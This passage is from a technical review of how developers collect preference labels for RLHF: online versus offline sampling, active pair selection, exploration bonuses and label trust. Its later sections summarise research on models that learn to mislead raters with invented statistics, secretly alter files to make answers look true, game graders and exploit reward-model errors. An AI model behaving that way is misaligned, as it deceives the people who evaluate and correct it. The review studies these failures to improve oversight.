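rounds, with one labelled pair per round. At beta = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. The same holds when DPO collects larger batches or uses only labels from pi_ref.

Xie and colleagues propose XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss. The bonus makes the policy less likely to produce responses already sampled from pi_ref, so it tries others. Under their assumptions, the number of labels needed no longer grows exponentially as beta falls. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other versions of online DPO with significantly fewer preference labels.

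Fewer labels do not necessarily mean a cheap search. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count the labels and the generated samples separately. Their example has one hidden good response, whose features an algorithm can learn only by sampling it. The algorithm can either search through a vast number of possible reward weights or keep sampling from pi_ref until the response appears. Unless it labels at least an eighth of all possible responses, the number of samples it needs is at least of order

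min(exp(beta^2 d/2), exp(1/(2 beta)), C),

where d is the number of features and C is the largest allowed ratio between a response's probability under the target policy and under pi_ref. At beta = 0.05, with at least 8,000 features and poor enough coverage, this is about 22,000 samples, ignoring constants. It applies even if the algorithm can sample from any tilted policy in the model class, because finding a tilt that favours the hidden response is itself difficult.

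Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that keeps the number of labels low. It first draws many pairs from pi_ref and requests labels only for those whose feature differences are poorly represented in the data so far. It then fits a reward model, discards its predictions in directions that remain uncertain, and uses rejection sampling to generate responses from the resulting tilt. The number of labels depends on the number of features, beta and the desired accuracy, but not on C, though the number of generated samples still grows with C. If the target policy nearly always gives an answer that pi_ref produces once in a million attempts, developers need on the order of a million samples to find it, even if they label only a few.

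Locating the region is therefore mainly a computing problem when good responses are rare but recognizable from their features. But these are worst-case results, and a real reward model may give higher scores to intermediate responses that lead toward better ones. Kim and colleagues note that the lower bounds cover whether a learner finds the good response, not how quickly its errors shrink afterward. The sampling bound also assumes that the hidden response is not supplied directly, which a human expert or a stronger model could do.

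### Informative labels in the wrong place

Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that labels chosen to improve a reward model overall may do little for the current policy. They first trained an agent to reach a goal on a 10-by-10 map. One rule chose clips of the agent's behaviour at random, and another chose the clips on which several reward models disagreed most. Both rules often selected clips from places the current policy no longer visited. Choosing only recent clips led to faster learning with the same training method.

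Hu and colleagues tested whether labelling a broader range of behaviour would help on simulated locomotion tasks. Performance fell when 20% or 50% of the labels went to clips from the agent's whole history instead of its recent behaviour. They conclude that labels are more useful when they guide the policy's next improvement than when they improve the reward model everywhere.

This is evidence against collecting labels far from the current policy, which is a risk when a pilot is used to target responses several nats ahead. But the extra clips came from earlier in the agent's training, whereas a pilot is meant to predict what the policy will produce after optimization. The robot also had to learn basic movements through many small improvements, while a language model may already produce some responses close to the target. The experiments strongly support checking that the policy can reach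 the responses people label, but they do not directly test labeling responses chosen with a pilot.

### An experiment to test pilot-aimed labels

A direct test would give two groups the same pilot reward model, trained on 10,000 comparisons. One group would label another 40,000 pairs from the starting policy, and the other would label 40,000 pairs from a trial policy trained against the pilot. Both would use the same prompts and labellers. Each group would then train a reward model from scratch on all 50,000 of its comparisons.

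Both groups would train new policies from pi_ref with the same algorithm and compare them at KL divergences of 2, 4 and 8 nats. Human raters, or a gold reward model that neither group can optimize against, would judge the results. Because the groups have the same number of labels and are compared at the same KL, neither more data nor further optimization could explain a difference between them. PILAF's published runs ended at different KL divergences, so they do not separate the effect of better labels from that of different amounts of optimization.

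The researchers should repeat the test with several random seeds and with pilots of different accuracy. If aiming works as in the normal example, its advantage should grow with KL when the pilot is accurate and become a disadvantage when the pilot is inaccurate. If labels from the starting policy work just as well at 8 nats, the reward model is already generalizing to the target region, and developers have little reason to generate responses there in advance.

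## How many labels does each approach save?

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) compared four algorithms by counting the labels each needed to produce an equally good policy. All four used the same starting policy, prompts and rater. The best algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a policy trained on 200,000 labels of the starting policy's responses.

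### Four algorithms and one simulated rater

The starting policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices simulated the rater, drawing labels at random using Bradley-Terry probabilities. The algorithms processed up to 200,000 varied prompts in batches of 64, with one label per prompt. The final measure was the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the simulated rater would prefer the trained policy's response to the starting policy's.

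| Algorithm | Pairs sent to the rater | Policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two responses from the starting policy | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Two responses from the latest policy, which changes every 400 batches | Restarts from the starting policy each time, with a reward model fitted to all labels so far |
| Online | A random two of 16 responses from the current policy | A small update after every batch |
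| Information-directed | The most uncertain pair among 16 responses from the current policy | As for online |

The information-directed algorithm measures uncertainty by attaching 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which scores responses slightly differently. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. For each pair, every network predicts the probability that the first response wins, and the algorithm picks the pair whose predictions vary most. In one example, the task was to classify a remark about drinking water as positive or negative. The predictions varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for the pair "positive" and "Neutral."

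This rule differs from picking the pair whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. If all 100 networks predict 50%, they all rate the two responses as equally good, and the variance is zero.

Online training also needed a way to keep performance from collapsing after a number of batches. The basic update pushes each response's log-probability up or down with a weight equal to its predicted chance of winning minus 1/2. If the first response wins with probability p, the two weights are p - 1/2 and 1/2 - p. They add up to zero, so training pushes one response down as hard as it pushes the other up. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number to both weights, which makes the net push on the sampled responses upward. This worked better than lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy.

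### Following the policy and choosing pairs

Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided selection each bring enormous gains, but they quantify only the combined gain. The design of the four algorithms makes it possible to estimate roughly how much each method contributes.

At 20,000 labels, the periodic algorithm does no better than the offline algorithm because the two are still identical. The periodic algorithm's first 400 batches, which contain 25,600 labels, are all on the starting policy's responses.

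The difference between offline and online reflects both the benefit of following the policy and changes to how the policy learns. The online algorithm trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, uses an extra batch of unlabelled prompts at each step, and adds the small positive term. Comparing online with information-directed is a cleaner test of choosing pairs, because the only other difference is a slightly larger output network for the reward model, which did not help the other algorithms.

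According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier methods of active exploration reduced the number of labels by a factor of 2 to 5. If choosing pairs contributed that much here, the online algorithm would account for the remaining factor of 2 to 5, since the two multiply to about 10. This is only a guess, because the earlier studies used different algorithms and a narrower range of prompts. The experiment also did not test choosing uncertain pairs from the starting policy, so it does not show how many labels selection would save a developer who labels only once.

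The online algorithms saved labels without generating more text overall. They draw 32 responses per label, 16 for the labelled prompt and 16 for an unlabelled one. The offline algorithm draws four, two for the label and two for policy training. At equal quality, the online algorithms therefore generate about 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels, compared with 800,000 responses for 200,000 labels for the offline algorithm.

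Speed is a bigger obstacle. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 310 updates, or six years at one batch a week. The method therefore needs labellers who answer while training is running.

### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also project that the information-directed algorithm with 1 million labels would match offline training with 1 billion. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

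win rate = 1 - 0.5 (n/a)^(-b)

to each algorithm's results, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants, and then extended both curves. The offline curve has to extend to 5,000 times the 200,000 labels in the experiment.

The shape of the curve matters a lot at that distance. When the win rate is close to 1, its log odds are about log 2 + b log(n/a), so if the reward gap were the same for every prompt, it would grow with log n. For the saving to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at 1 million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed algorithm as for the offline one.

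Other assumptions give much smaller projections. The table starts from a saving of exactly 10 at 20,000 labels and calculates the saving elsewhere.

| Assumption | At 2,000 labels | At 20,000 labels | At 1 million labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adaptive label is always worth ten offline labels | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both gains grow as sqrt(log n), with a larger multiplier for adaptive labelling | 6 | 10 | 25 |
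| Both algorithms follow curves of the fitted form | 0.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

The second row uses the growth law that Aouad and colleagues proposed for pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards. Their experiment could barely distinguish sqrt(log n) from log n over a 500-fold range, so a projection over a 5,000-fold range is very uncertain.

Adaptive labelling could in principle avoid square-root-log growth. When the normal example was labelled in rounds, equal batches raised the mean reward by equal amounts. Doubling the gain from 4 to 8 standard deviations would therefore raise the number of comparisons needed from 50,000 to 100,000, whereas under square-root-log growth the number would rise to 50,000^4.

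That example is very favourable to adaptive labelling. When rewards are independent, adaptive labelling saves no more than the logarithmic bound allows, and when the reward is linear in known features, it is unnecessary. It should help most between these extremes, when a reward model is reliable near its data but not far from it.

A tenfold saving in labels at one level of quality is consistent with all three rows of the table. Measuring the saving at several levels would show which row applies, and the lowest levels need the fewest labels to test first.

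### Online and offline training with the same labels

Sampling from the current policy can help even when nobody labels the new responses. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, relabelled four public datasets with an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model and gave the same labels to online and offline algorithms. The offline algorithm trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the labelled pairs. The online algorithm first fitted a preference model to those pairs, then used it to judge new pairs from the current policy. Online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets.

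This result concerns the value of fresh samples and does not measure how many human labels are saved. It also suggests that some of the gap between offline DPO and labelling in rounds comes from how the policy is trained, which a developer could improve without buying more labels.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the online algorithm did better only because its data covered more responses. They saved all of its pairs, shuffled them and used them for offline training. This helped little on most datasets. But the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training with a simpler loss that only imitates the preferred response, so how much the order of the data matters depends on the loss.

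In another test, Tang and colleagues sampled both responses in every pair from the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and labelled the pairs with the gold model. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting policy only slightly. Pairs that included one response from the starting policy worked better. Labels like these, from the target region, may therefore be of little use for training the starting policy directly, because the policy rarely produces such responses early in training. They did not test fitting a reward model to these labels and optimizing against it.

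*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of collecting labels at equal budgets. Its method labels small batches from the current policy, updates a reward model after each batch, and uses the reward model to label many more pairs for DPO. On four synthetic tasks, collecting labels during training worked much better than collecting the same number at the start. In one task, a 125-million-parameter model had to fit as many of 30 common words as possible into a 50-word answer. As the policy changed, a reward model trained once on 50,000 comparisons became little better than chance at some points.

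On the word task, D2PO needed about 100 new labels to reach the same reward that online DPO without a reward model reached with about 300. Each method also used 1,600 initial comparisons, so the totals are about 1,700 and 1,900, a saving of about 11%. On a task with mathematical expressions, D2PO had no clear advantage over online DPO.

Singhal and colleagues also tried labelling the pairs with the smallest predicted reward gap, but this generally did no better than choosing pairs at random. The rule does not distinguish pairs whose predicted gap is uncertain from pairs predicted with high confidence to be equal, which may explain why Asghari and colleagues' rule did better.

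The results for ordinary chat were less clear. The starting policy scored 7.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0. With 500 labels from GPT-4, D2PO reached a higher reward than the other methods and scored 8.3%, compared with 6.4% for online DPO. When a different reward model supplied the labels, D2PO scored 6.3%, compared with 10.4% for the method it was tested against.

### When other models' responses work better

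A weak policy may learn more from other models' responses than from its own. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five models with DPO on one of two sets of pairs. One set came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses from many models, and the other from the policy itself. Both sets used the same prompts and were labelled by the same preference model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one round. The last column shows how often the policy's own responses beat those from UltraFeedback before training.

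| Starting policy | Before training | Trained on UltraFeedback responses | Trained on its own responses | Own responses won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% | 35% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 22% |

Only Llama-3, the strongest model, did better with its own responses. For Zephyr, the best choice changed during training. After one round on UltraFeedback, a second round on its own responses raised its win rate to 33.3%, compared with 23.8% for a second round on UltraFeedback.

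Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. At first, the policy rarely produces good responses, so it benefits from varied examples that show what people prefer. Once it can produce good responses, higher-quality pairs help more. To check this, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better but less varied than those in UltraFeedback. Training on these responses raised the win rate to only 13.5% when done in the first round, but to 29.3% when done in a second round after one on UltraFeedback.

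Developers can also use the comparison in the table's last column as a test before buying a large batch of labels. They take two responses from each source for a set of prompts, compare them across sources, and use the source that wins more often. A few hundred comparisons are usually enough to tell a 60% win rate from 50%. The test failed in one case. After a round of training on its own responses, Zephyr's responses beat UltraFeedback's 58% of the time, but another round on UltraFeedback helped more.

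Mixing the policy's own responses with responses from other models can also work better than using either alone. In *AIR* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on four pairs per prompt. It scored 1.4 points higher when one of its own responses was paired with each of four from other models than when all the responses came from other models, and 2.6 points higher than when all were its own. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which developers generate one batch of responses from the policy before training and mix it with existing data.

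The type of task may matter too. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports experiments supporting the hypothesis that on-policy data mainly help on tasks with right or wrong answers, such as mathematics, and make little difference for open-ended writing. The results for Llama-3 and Zephyr do not fit this well, because the source of the pairs made a large difference on a benchmark of general instructions.

Even responses from weaker models can be useful. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that Llama 3 models improved when they learned to prefer weak responses to even weaker ones, although imitating the better of the two made them worse. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) extends this to reasoning, always marking a 7-billion-parameter model's responses as preferred to a 3-billion-parameter model's. Such pairs need no human labels. They can help when the better of two poor responses differs from the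 worse in the same way that the stronger model needs to improve, but they can't show the point at which more of the same quality stops being an improvement.

### Exploration bonuses

XPO is one of several methods that use an exploration bonus. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove that one common theoretical form of the bonus has no effect under a KL penalty. This form trains the reward model to raise the highest KL-regularized value that any policy could reach, which is beta log Z by the derivation of the tilted policy. Training can raise this value by adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt, which changes neither the predicted labels nor the policy. XPO and similar methods avoid the problem in practice because their approximations discourage common responses.

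The corrected bonuses of Li and colleagues raised win rates by about 1 to 3 percentage points over iterative DPO with a KL penalty. The gain was larger on mathematics problems that the starting policy rarely solved. The share of OlympiadBench problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 57.8% to about 65%. This fits the theory that exploration matters most when good responses are rare.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger bonus to pairs whose feature differences are poorly represented in earlier comparisons. After three rounds, the method had a win rate of 74.1% on new prompts, compared with 72.5% for DPO and 72.9% for XPO. Interpolating between its second and third rounds suggests that it would match DPO's final result with about 10% fewer labels. On a broader set of prompts, the same calculation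 gives a saving of about 16%.

### Why the savings are not on one scale

These percentages are not comparable with the tenfold saving of Asghari and colleagues, because the baselines differ. Zhang and colleagues measure their saving against a method that already labels the current policy's responses, and PILAF's estimated saving of over 40% in its second round uses the same kind of baseline. Asghari and colleagues compare their method with one that labels only the starting policy's responses. Multiplying the savings together would also be wrong, since two methods may correct the same weakness in the data.

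The studies also count labels differently. D2PO's threefold saving excludes most of the labels the method used. For their offline algorithm, Asghari and colleagues stored about 20 versions of the policy and chose the one with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts. With human raters, that choice could take about 20,000 further judgements, as many as the information-directed algorithm needed for training.

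Most of the studies also do not compare policies at the same KL divergence. Tang and colleagues do, but Asghari and colleagues penalize divergence from a moving average of recent policies, so their policies may end up at very different distances from the starting policy. The raters range from GPT-4 to small reward models, and a method that suits one may not suit another. Asghari and colleagues also say they have not given enough detail for others to reproduce their results.

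A decisive comparison would have four groups:

| | Random pairs | Most uncertain pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy's responses | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Current policy's responses | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Every group would have the same total number of labels, including those used for pilot models, tuning and choosing a final version. They would generate the same number of responses, so that the groups using random pairs could spend the spare computation on policy training. They would also use the same rater, reward-model design and policy-training algorithm, including any term that prevents collapse. The researchers would compare the final policies at several fixed KL divergences and repeat each run with different random seeds.

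Comparing groups 1 and 3 would show how many labels following the policy saves, and comparing groups 1 and 2 would show how many choosing pairs saves. Group 4 would show whether the two savings multiply. Repeating the experiment with budgets from 2,000 to 200,000 labels would show whether the saving grows with scale, as the thousandfold projection requires.

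## Can labels from the target region be trusted?

The number of labels matters only if the labels are right. The theorems behind labelling in rounds and optimal design assume that raters judge distant responses by the same rule as ordinary ones, apart from random noise. Sceptics reply that optimization favours whatever raters reward, including responses they reward by mistake. If raters misjudge the optimized policy's responses, labelling more of those responses trains the next reward model to repeat the mistake.

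### Persuasive wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human raters. The study trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and another to write programs. The question-answering model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Its reward came either from a reward model trained on human judgements of such arguments or from a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena preferences. The programming model earned its reward when its program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, because raters in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests of their own.

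Thirty-five raters then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after optimization, and both earned more for correct judgements. Optimization changed the judgements much more than it changed how often the outputs were correct, which barely moved. The last column covers problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

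| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The error rates show how well labels distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If half of the answers are right, the approval rate for right answers minus the approval rate for wrong ones equals 1 - 2 × (error rate). With the general reward model, where about half were right, this difference fell from 18 points to 4. The number of labels needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to its square, so raters would have to supply about 26 times as many. With the task-specific reward model, on the same assumption, the difference fell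 from 14 points to -17. Raters approved wrong answers more often than right ones, so extra labels would make the next reward model worse.

The raters tried at least as hard when judging the optimized model. They spent slightly longer on its programs, which had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The optimized question-answering model supported wrong answers with invented statistics that raters found convincing.

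It is much less clear that ordinary training produces such responses. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the reward models never saw the passage, while the policy saw only a shortened version that lacked the information needed to answer in 86% to 88% of cases. A model without that information can still learn to sound right, even though it can't learn to answer correctly. When they gave both models the full passages, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

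The critics' correction covers only the general reward model, and they did not repeat the human study. The missing text was also not the only factor, because with Llama 3.1 the true accuracy no longer fell even when the passages were cut. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique, includes a reply in which Wen and colleagues defend withholding the passage as a way to simulate raters who have no time to check it, and add that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. The critics also found shortened inputs in the programming task, but would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect there.

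The size of the effect in a well-run project is therefore unknown. The critique does not change the finding that the raters approved most of the wrong answers they saw. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes similar habits among people evaluating ordinary chatbot answers. They skimmed, had trouble detecting contradictions and subtle bias, and gave mostly positive scores even to outdated or contradictory content. That study does not compare answers before and after optimization, so it supports the claim that raters have this weakness, but not that the weakness grows after optimization.

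Labels can also be wrong when raters cannot see everything the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* considers a model that gives a desirable answer and secretly modifies a file to make the answer appear true. A rater who sees only the answer rewards the whole sequence of actions, including the file modification. Collecting comparisons from a different region cannot fix this, because the missing evidence is outside the response that the rater reads.

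### Models that learn to please a grader

Even if raters judge everything they see correctly, their labels can mislead developers when the policy behaves well because it expects a grader to reward that behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) measured this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

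They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leaders prefer honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. The difference between the copies shows how much behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% after training on those in which it prefers honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

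The grader's influence also rose on average across 14 coding evaluations, while the influence of other parties' preferences stayed fairly constant. Separately, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points. These experiments concern reinforcement learning on capabilities, so they don't show how much training on human comparisons would increase the grader's influence.

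The responses collected for labelling may differ from those the same policy produces when it expects no grader. If so, labels from the optimized policy cover the wrong part of its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues point out that a policy which correctly anticipates the grader earns high reward, so there is nothing for training to penalize. Developers could reduce the mismatch by sampling responses from real use, as Meta does for its chat characters, but someone still has to notice the bad responses.

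### Telling two good responses apart

Even honest, careful raters give noisy labels when two responses are nearly equal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.2 lets the better response win 55% of the time. The share of wins in n labels has a standard error of about 0.5/sqrt(n), so placing 55% at the edge of the 95% interval around a coin flip takes

n = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.0498)^2, or about 390 labels.

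At that number, the experiment reaches the 95% level only about half the time. Reaching it four times in five takes about 790.

How often such close pairs arise depends on the optimizer. In the normal example, the exact tilted policy's rewards are as spread out as the starting policy's, so the average reward gap between two responses stays at 1.1. Best-of-8,100 sampling reaches a similar mean, but its rewards cluster near the top, so the average gap is about 0.35.

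Random noise is the easier part of the sceptical case to answer, because a reward model can learn from labels pooled across many close pairs instead of 390 labels for each. If checking a source raises the reward by 0.2, one label on each of 390 pairs whose responses differ only in this respect can replace 390 labels on a single pair. Choosing the wrong response in one such pair also reduces the reward by only 0.2.

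A consistent rater bias does not average out, and it decides more comparisons as the true differences in quality shrink. Suppose one response is worse than another by 0.2 reward units, but raters favor its confident tone by 0.3. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the worse response wins 52.5% of the labels, so collecting more labels makes the reward model rank it higher more reliably.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

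*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies another way for the policy to go wrong, in which a few responses have extreme errors. The paper treats the reward model's score as the true reward plus an error. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. It proves that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any given average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

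The proof builds such a policy by raising the probability of scores above a high threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score. If F(t) is the share of the starting policy's responses above t, the cost is approximately

KL = (c/t) log[(c/t)/F(t)].

Suppose c = 10 and t = 10,000. If F(t) = 1/t^3, the policy can raise its average score by at least about 10 points with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, and a higher threshold reduces the divergence further. If F(t) = exp(-t), the same gain requires about 10 nats. The penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, but in the first case it allows the gain even when the extreme scores come from errors and the true quality of the responses hardly changes.

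The tilted policy is also undefined in this case, because its normalizing constant Z, the average of exp(r_hat/beta), is infinite at every beta when the score is heavy-tailed. In contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the true reward grows without limit as beta falls, provided that it has no upper bound.

They then tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model gave roughly normal scores on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it cannot rule out extreme errors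 elsewhere, but it gives little reason to think such errors drive overoptimization today.

Selecting for high scores can fail even when errors have light tails, because errors and quality are usually related. In one of their examples, errors average zero at every level of quality but vary only among responses whose quality is within one standard deviation of the mean. Selecting for ever higher scores then picks ordinary responses whose errors happen to raise their scores, instead of excellent ones.

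Labels from the optimized policy would repair a heavy-tailed error if raters recognized the bad responses and the sample contained them. With t = 10,000, one response in a thousand is extreme, so 50,000 comparisons of two responses each contain about 100 extreme responses. With t = 1,000,000, one in 100,000 is extreme, and the same batch contains about one. Developers should therefore send raters the highest-scoring responses as well as a random sample. However, each label may expose only one kind of error, and another kind may take its place.

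Bounding the reward is easier. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the failure, though it would distort a task such as trading, where rare large gains and losses matter. With preference labels, a bound usually loses little information. A reward gap of 10 already implies that the better response wins 99.995% of the time, so comparisons contain almost no evidence about larger gaps.

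### Low training error with a poor policy

No heavy tail is needed for a reward model with excellent accuracy on its training distribution to produce a bad policy. The normal example shows how small the error can be. Suppose one response in a million from the starting policy is of a special kind, with a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores it at 5.45. It scores every other response perfectly. Its root-mean-square error under the starting policy is

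sqrt(10^-6) × 5.45 = 0.005.

At beta = 0.25, tilting multiplies the relative probability of the overrated responses by exp(21.8). They then make up half of the optimized policy's output, and the average true reward is 2 instead of 4. At beta = 0.5, they make up only 0.7% of the output, so the same reward model is nearly harmless.

A batch of 50,000 comparisons from the starting policy has only a 10% chance of containing one or more of these responses. In a batch from the optimized policy, about three-quarters of the pairs would contain at least one. Half of all pairs would compare a response worth 0 with one worth about 4, and a reliable rater would usually label these correctly. In this case, the only problem is where the labels were collected, and a few dozen labels from the optimized policy would expose the error. If the responses are the persuasive wrong answers from Wen and colleagues'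 study, those labels would confirm the error instead.

Correct labels collected from one optimized policy may also fail to train another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) showed in small simulated environments that a reward model trained alongside one policy can fail when used to train a new policy from scratch. How badly it failed depended on the reward model's design and on which behaviour the dataset contained. Restarting from pi_ref therefore also tests a new reward model, because it can reveal errors that the current policy may already have passed on the way to the target.

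### More time, assistance and rubrics

Better labels are worth a lot where ordinary ones are poor. If optimization has made each label worth 1/26 as much, developers could pay many times the ordinary price for a label of the original quality and still get more value for their money. No number of ordinary labels will be enough where raters approve wrong answers more often than right ones.

Time may matter as much as expertise. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers for the reading task, so people can judge these questions when they have long enough. Wen and colleagues did not vary the raters' ability or the time allowed, so their results do not show how much either would help. However, the models they trained directly on correctness misled raters far less often when wrong, which suggests that better labels would remove much of the incentive to persuade.

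AI systems can also help raters check a response, for example by breaking the task into parts, generating test cases, writing critiques or debating each other. Generating tests would suit programming, where raters wrote only a few simple tests and the benchmark averaged 34 per problem. Asghari and colleagues expect direct comparison of responses to become too difficult, so they propose having people check an AI system's explanation of why one response is better. But Wen and colleagues warned in 2024 that most studies of such assistance had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. An automatic detector that worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code was little better than chance on their optimized model.

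Rubrics replace an overall preference with a list of yes-or-no criteria. *Chasing the Tail* uses a simple theory to justify concentrating on excellent responses. The theory assumes that the reward model assigns the correct set of scores but to the wrong responses, so only the location of its errors matters. If the reward model reverses the order of the top 20%, strong optimization ends with responses at the 80th percentile of the starting policy. If it orders the top 10% correctly and misjudges the rest, the policy still comes close to the best possible win rate at moderate KL.

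In the experiments, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt. It then examined the two highest-scoring candidate responses and added criteria that distinguished them. For one medical question, it added a requirement to mention urgent imaging, which only one of two otherwise tied answers met. The table shows how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's direct judgements and the final policy's win rate on medical questions. Ties count as errors, so accuracy can fall below 50%.

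| Rubric | Accuracy on stronger responses | Accuracy on weaker responses | Medical win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| Refined with one pair of strong responses | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Refined with four such pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Refined with four more diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

Refinement helped most where the judge found responses hardest to separate, and training also ran longer before quality fell. Even so, the best rubric failed to reproduce about half of GPT-4.1's choices among the stronger responses. The same model wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the experiment does not show whether rubrics correct a mistaken judge. A criterion such as "supports the claim with evidence" would reward an invented statistic unless someone checks it.

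### The limits of simulated raters

Most of the main experiments on where to collect comparisons cannot detect rater error in the target region. Gao et al., Feng et al., Aouad et al. and Asghari et al. all used a fixed gold reward model both to supply the labels and to grade the final policy. The gold model applies the same rule to a response 8 nats away as to an ordinary one, and the experiments treat that rule as correct by definition. If an optimized response exploits a flaw in the gold model, the experiment records an improvement.

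These experiments do show whether a small reward model learns a fixed rule more efficiently from one set of pairs than from another. Asghari and colleagues hope that their simulator's complex choices make the results more likely to carry over to people, but the simulator still follows a fixed rule. If human accuracy falls with distance from the starting policy, the experiments overstate the savings from labelling the target region. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

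Human evaluation alone does not show whether the labels can be trusted. In the studies by Ziegler and colleagues and by Anthropic, people preferred policies trained with newer labels, but raters who share a weakness with the labellers will also approve responses that exploit it. The labels have to be checked against an outcome that raters cannot influence.

### A test with human raters

Researchers could use tasks with hidden correct answers, such as programs with a private test suite or questions about long documents. They would train policies to 2, 4 and 8 nats from the starting policy, then ask raters to compare right and wrong answers from each policy, including the starting one. They would match the pairs for difficulty so that the effect of harder problems isn't mistaken for worse judgement. They would mainly measure raters' accuracy at each distance.

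Several people should label every pair independently, because repeated labels distinguish random noise from errors the raters share. If each rater has an independent 60% chance of being right on any pair, a majority of five is right 68% of the time. If all five always agree and are right on 60% of pairs, the majority is still right only 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 74% to 67%, researchers would need about 660 separate pairs at each distance, far fewer than a typical training set contains.

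The researchers would then collect four sets of comparisons, spending the same labelling budget on each. Ordinary raters would judge one set of responses from the starting policy and one from the optimized policy, and raters with more time and assistance would do the same. The researchers would train new policies from each set to the same KL divergences and grade them against the hidden answers. If ordinary labels on the optimized policy's responses raise approval but not correctness, developers should improve the labels before buying more.
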